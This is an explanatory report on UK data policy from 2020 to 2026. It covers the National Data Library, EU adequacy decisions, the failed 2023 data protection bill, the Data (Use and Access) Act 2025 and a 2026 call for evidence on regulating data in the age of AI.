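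DSIT's *National Data Library* (2026), a progress update from January, put the funding at more than £100 million and announced five trial projects, two of which involve AI directly. In one, officials will explore how to prepare legal data from the National Archives so that AI systems can give small businesses cheap legal guidance. The other would combine Met Office data with AI tools to help businesses and councils plan for the weather. DSIT had also published guidelines on making government datasets ready for AI.

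The National Data Library opened in June 2026 as a new version of data.gov.uk, the government's 16-year-old website for public data. It offered only aggregated data that did not identify anyone, according to Global Government Forum's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project* (2026). By October the team had published more than 70 pages of selected data on subjects such as transport and the environment. *The National Data Library* (Lanman and Panayotova, 2026) explains that the site links to data that other public bodies publish and does not store it centrally. The team has removed 60,818 broken links, which helped cut the share of failing links from over 30% to about 7%.

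That work is useful, but it falls far short of a library for training AI. The roadmap of the National Data Library (2026) lists "AI features" under "Later", among aims the team has not committed to. The project's current scope excludes storing data, providing tools to exchange it and making departments publish it. Researchers who need more sensitive data have to go elsewhere, such as to Genomics England's secure platform or the separate Health Data Research Service, which DSIT expects to be fully running in December 2030.

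An earlier Open Data Institute test suggests why putting data online is not enough. Computer Weekly's *Why the UK must lead on data to unlock AI’s full potential* reports that Common Crawl, a large web archive that AI developers use for training, had collected 13,556 pages from data.gov.uk by April 2024. Yet when the institute asked AI models 195 questions, the models correctly cited the site's statistics only five times. Newer models that search the web may do better, but they still need working links and clear descriptions of the data.

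Many of the obstacles are the ones DCMS described in 2020. Global Government Forum interviewed 12 of the UK's most senior civil servants, and several agreed that the law is rarely the main barrier to sharing data between departments. They blamed perceived risk and weak incentives. Ipsos' *National Data Library Report* (2026), based on ten focus groups and ten interviews in early 2025, found that members of the public wanted to know who could access which data, and for what purpose.

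Divided responsibility for AI and data is another old problem. In 2020 Whittingdale was responsible for data policy but not AI policy, and by February 2021 two departments shared AI policy while the Cabinet Office handled the use of AI inside government. In July 2026 Civil Service World's *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* criticised putting AI policy in a different department from digital and data policy, on the grounds that this could make good decisions even harder.

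## A "pro-growth and trusted" data regime outside the EU

The UK's rules on personal data came almost entirely from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The UK kept it after Brexit as the UK GDPR, but Parliament could now amend the law. In mission two, DCMS described the data regime it wanted, meaning the laws, regulators and guidance that govern the use of data.

DCMS used "pro-growth" to mean rules that were "not too burdensome for the average company" and neither needlessly complex nor vague. It promised practical guidance on new technologies, chances to experiment safely and more help for small firms. It used "trusted" to mean that data protection standards would stay high, organisations would be open about how they used data, and people could choose whether to share theirs. DCMS thought the two aims were compatible because people who trust the rules are more willing to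 share data.

The plan was cautious. DCMS wrote mostly about maintaining the existing regime, and in its account of mission two it named no rule that it considered too burdensome.

### How data adequacy works

EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The European Commission can lift most of these restrictions for a country by making an adequacy decision, a formal finding that the country protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The UK needed such a decision after Brexit.

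Suppose a company in Dublin pays a firm in Leeds to run its payroll. With an adequacy decision, the company can send its employees' names, salaries and bank details to Leeds as easily as to Cork. Without one, the two firms would normally sign standard contractual clauses committing the Leeds firm to protect the data, and fill in the details of each kind of transfer. They would also have to assess whether the clauses give enough protection in practice, and add safeguards such as encryption if they don't. The Dublin company might find it simpler to hire a firm in Cork.

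The UK makes its own adequacy decisions about data leaving the UK. If the Leeds firm uses a help desk in a country that the UK has not approved, it needs similar clauses and a risk assessment. This can apply even if the data stays on a server in Leeds and the help desk only views it remotely, as the UK government's *Data flows you can trust* (2026) explains. Among organisations that send personal data abroad under formal safeguards, 43% use the EU's standard clauses with a UK addendum, and 31% use adequacy decisions.

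In mission five, DCMS aimed to secure adequacy from the EU and to grant it to more countries. It also planned to include data in trade deals and to work with the G20 on making national rules compatible. But the two adequacy aims can conflict. Once the Dublin company's data is in Leeds, the Leeds firm may be able to send it on to any country the UK has approved, including those the EU has not. Each such approval gives the Commission more reason to reconsider its own approval of the UK.

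### The case for changing the rules

The government argued that the UK could now write its own data rules, that simpler rules would cut costs and encourage innovation, and that simplifying them need not weaken protection. It concluded that the country could grow faster and still receive data freely from the EU.

A British company that sells to people in the EU must follow the EU's GDPR even if Parliament changes UK law. If UK rules diverge, that company has to work with two sets of rules or apply the stricter one everywhere. The savings from divergence would therefore go mainly to firms that operate only in the UK, such as hairdressers and local letting agents.

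Whittingdale was particularly concerned about small firms. In 2023 he told the Commons that they had complained of the GDPR's complexity, uncertainty and cost. This is plausible, because a small firm may have to read much the same guidance as a large one.

The size of the benefit is less clear. In Whittingdale (2023), *Part 2*, a speech on the reform bill he was taking through Parliament, he put the benefit of the government's latest amendments at £10.6 billion over ten years, or about 0.04% of GDP a year. One amendment put the National Underground Asset Register, which maps pipes and cables, into law. He valued the register at £490 million a year, or £4.9 billion over a decade, so nearly half of the total may have come from a measure that has little to do with simpler data protection.

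Whether simplification weakens protection depends on the rule. Whittingdale's best example was the cookie banner. People click "yes" without reading, so the banners protect almost nobody, and showing them only for intrusive cookies might get people to read them. But making it easier for firms to refuse people who ask to see their own data saves the firms money by taking something away from those people. The government proposed changes of both kinds.

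The last part of the argument depends on the Commission, which does not require a country to copy the GDPR. Whittingdale often pointed out that New Zealand has adequacy with a different law. But the UK government cannot know in advance how much divergence the Commission will accept. Small exporters are among the firms with most to lose from a wrong guess, because they can least afford lawyers to draft contracts.

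### Whittingdale's statements in 2020 and 2021

In November 2020, with the transition period about to end, Whittingdale told the Open Data Institute's summit that he saw no reason for the EU to refuse the UK an adequacy decision. He admitted that the government did not control the decision and that time was "beginning to run short", as Computer Weekly reported. Ministers had been encouraging businesses to prepare alternative ways to transfer data. Approval was uncertain even though the UK was still applying the EU's own GDPR.

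The Commission adopted two adequacy decisions for the UK on 28 June 2021, one for general use and one for law enforcement. Three days later, Whittingdale (2021) told Parliament that the EU had "rightly recognised" the UK's high standards. He said the two sides would deal with each other as "sovereign equals" and the UK would assess for itself whether the EU was safe for British data. He was already promising a "fully independent UK framework", although the Commission had approved the UK when UK rules were still very close to the EU's.

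Whittingdale (2021) gave the details on 10 September 2021, when he launched a ten-week consultation called "Data: a new direction". A year earlier DCMS had written of maintaining the data regime, but he now spoke of a "bold new data regime outside of the EU" and called data "a huge strategic asset". He said that three years after the GDPR took effect there was "persistent uncertainty" about how to apply it, especially to technologies such as machine learning. For example, a company that collected customer records for billing might not know whether it could use them to train an AI system.

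Whittingdale promised to simplify the use of data for researchers and "developers of AI". The Information Commissioner's Office would have to take account of how its work affected competition and innovation. He proposed clearer complaints procedures for the public and action on nuisance calls, possibly with higher fines. He also repeated, almost word for word, the 2020 strategy's statement that high standards help businesses and consumers to thrive.

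In his statement, he named the United States and Singapore as countries with which the UK wanted its own agreements. He did not mention the EU's adequacy decisions, which were less than eleven weeks old, or say that the reforms might put anything at risk. He left office before the consultation closed on 19 November.

### Whittingdale's return and the 2023 bill

Ministers turned the proposals into a bill in 2022 and replaced it with a revised version, the Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill, in March 2023. Whittingdale welcomed it from the back benches on 17 April. In Whittingdale (2023), *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill Debate*, he said there was "clearly a value" in EU adequacy, but that nobody should think losing it would be "a complete disaster", because companies could use contract clauses instead. Four days later the government announced that he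 would cover for the data minister, Julia Lopez, during her maternity leave, which put him in charge of the bill.

Privacy World's *The UK's new Minister for Data and Digital Infrastructure suggests that loss* (2023), from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, warned that his remark might increase doubts in the EU about the UK's commitment to adequacy. The firm, which had helped many clients with such transfers, said the alternatives would add cost and complexity with "absolutely no material benefits in return", even though law firms earn money from such complexity. Whittingdale heard a similar view at the bill committee on 10 May, when he asked Vivienne Artz, a witness with long experience of international transfers, to explain the advantages of adequacy. She said that using model clauses was often "an expensive paperwork exercise".

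Privacy campaigners thought the bill would weaken people's rights. Open Rights Group's *Briefing* lists the parts the group most disliked, including provisions that would narrow the definition of personal data, make it easier to refuse people's requests and let ministers set the regulator's strategic priorities. The narrower definition was probably the most important, since data that no longer counts as personal loses all of the law's protections.

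Other critics feared that the plans would endanger the UK's adequacy status with the EU. Linkomies reports in *ICO fully supportive of DPDI Bill after some fine tuning* that the European Parliament's civil liberties committee severely criticised them. In the Commons, the Liberal Democrat Layla Moran said that science companies in her Oxford constituency worried that moving away from EU standards would create more red tape for them rather than less.

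The best support for Whittingdale's case came from the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, who told the committee that nothing in the bill put adequacy at risk. Edwards said that New Zealand, Israel and Canada all had adequacy, although their laws lacked many features of the GDPR. He had been New Zealand's privacy commissioner and knew how the European Commission worked. He also had reason to object if the bill threatened his office's independence. But the European Commission would make the decision on adequacy.

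Whittingdale also made a concession in November 2023, when he removed a proposed ministerial veto over the regulator's codes of practice. The Information Commissioner would have to consider a minister's recommendations but could reject them. When Moran asked him to guarantee that the bill would not endanger adequacy, he guaranteed only that it contained nothing "that we believe" would do so. The European Commission would decide on adequacy, so he could hardly have promised more.

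He was less open to further scrutiny of the bill. The government had added many amendments after the committee finished its work, including one that would give the Department for Work and Pensions access to financial data to detect benefit fraud. Labour's Chris Bryant wanted to send the bill back to committee. Whittingdale (2023), *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, replied that most of the changes were technical, that the fraud measure had been government policy since May 2022, and that it would save about £500 million by the end of 2028–29. Even so, adding such an intrusive power after detailed scrutiny had ended was a poor way to build a trusted regime.

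The bill never became law because it fell when the government called the 2024 general election (Wilkins, 2025, *The Data (Use and Access) Bill is introduced*).

### What survived in the 2025 Act

Labour won the election and introduced the Data (Use and Access) Bill that October. It closely resembled the Conservative bill in many respects, according to Clifford Chance's *UK data reform resurrected* (2024). DSIT's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes* (2024) list the National Data Strategy and "Data: a new direction" among the consultations behind Labour's bill. Parliament passed the bill on 11 June 2025, after the two Houses sent it back and forth nine times in a dispute over AI and copyright, as Foot Anstey's *UK Parliament passes Data (Use and Access) Bill following parliamentary "ping-pong"* (2025) describes.

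| Proposal in the 2023 bill | Outcome in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Narrower definition of personal data | Dropped |
| Fewer duties to keep records and assess risks | Dropped |
| "Senior responsible individuals" in place of data protection officers | Dropped |
| Easier refusal of people's requests for their data | Dropped |
| Ministers set strategic priorities for the regulator | Dropped |
| Automated decisions allowed in more cases | Kept |
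| More flexible test for approving other countries | Kept |
| A commission in place of the single Information Commissioner | Kept |
| Powers to set up Smart Data schemes | Kept |

Labour removed many of the measures that would have cut paperwork for the small firms Whittingdale wanted to help, but kept more of those that would help organisations use data in new ways, including for AI.

Automated decisions are the clearest example. Under the GDPR, a bank could generally let software reject a loan application without human involvement only if the applicant had consented, a contract required it or another law allowed it. Under the 2025 Act, it can usually do so without meeting these conditions, though stricter rules still apply to sensitive data such as health records. However, the bank must tell the applicant about the decision and let them contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

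Bojana Bellamy, another witness to the 2023 committee, preferred this approach. She thought it unrealistic to restrict automated decisions when AI would be making more and more of them, and that people's power came from the right to challenge a decision. Privacy International's *PI's response to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, from September 2026, objects that the change moves the burden from organisations to individuals. The law may be simpler for the bank but protect applicants less, and the shift in burden is a serious problem if few rejected applicants know their rights or have time to use them.

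### The EU's verdict

The 2021 adequacy decisions were due to expire in June 2025. The Commission extended them by six months to assess the new Act, and in July it proposed to renew them.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, then gave its opinion in *Draft UK adequacy decisions* (2025). It welcomed the "continuing alignment" between the two systems and found that most of the UK's changes clarified the law or made it easier to follow. But it asked the Commission to watch several things closely, including UK ministers' power to change the rules on transfers and automated decisions through regulations, which get less scrutiny from Parliament. The board saw a risk of divergence in such powers, which Whittingdale had defended in April 2023 on the grounds that the law has to keep up with fast-moving technology.

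The board was also concerned about onward transfers. Under the 2025 Act, the UK can approve transfers to a country if its protection is "not materially lower" than the UK's own. The board noted that the test does not mention government access to data, people's ability to seek redress, or an independent regulator. It also wanted the Commission to monitor the UK's reported use of secret notices requiring companies to get around encryption. Adequacy can therefore depend on surveillance policy as well as data protection law.

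On 19 December 2025 the Commission renewed both decisions until 27 December 2031, with a review after four years (European Commission, *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow*, 2025). Whittingdale was right that the UK could change its law and keep adequacy, but the Commission was judging Labour's milder Act and never had to rule on the bill he had defended. Marks & Clerk (2026), an intellectual property firm, called continued data flows from the EU the "paramount consideration" behind the Act and a constraint on how far the UK could change its rules.

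### The 2026 call for evidence

On 15 July, only a year after the Act passed, the UK government published *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data‑intensive technologies* (2026), which sought evidence on whether the country needed more guidance, targeted changes or "more fundamental reform". The questions covered access to data, accuracy and fairness, responsibility when several organisations handle the same data, people's rights, and whether the current framework suits AI. They did not cover copyright.

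Data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, but AI developers often want as much as they can get. People can ask a company to erase their data, but it may be hard to remove what a trained model has learned from it. The government also asked how the law should treat AI agents, which can act on a person's behalf. Like Whittingdale in 2021, it worried that uncertainty about the law discourages innovation.

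In a companion call for evidence on international transfers, the government promised that any future policy would take account of the need to keep data flowing between the UK and the EU. Both calls closed on 9 September. By then Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister, and Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* says it is unclear whether the new government will take the work on AI further.

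Privacy International wants stronger protection. It argues that companies using AI may no longer be able to tell what personal data they hold, which makes rights such as access and erasure hard to exercise. It also wants some uses banned, including live biometric identification.

The EU is also reconsidering its rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to digital law that would amend the GDPR. Marks & Clerk considers the changes modest but thinks the shift in European opinion gives the UK a chance to simplify its law. If the EU relaxes its standards, the UK could do the same with less risk to its adequacy status.

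Reform UK would go much further. In August 2026 its leader, Nigel Farage, proposed replacing the UK GDPR with a law modelled on New Zealand's and said the UK would keep its EU adequacy status (Stan, 2026, *Reform wants to scrap GDPR. It is being sued under GDPR*). Whittingdale had also used New Zealand as his example in 2023, but to argue that the UK could diverge "to a limited extent".
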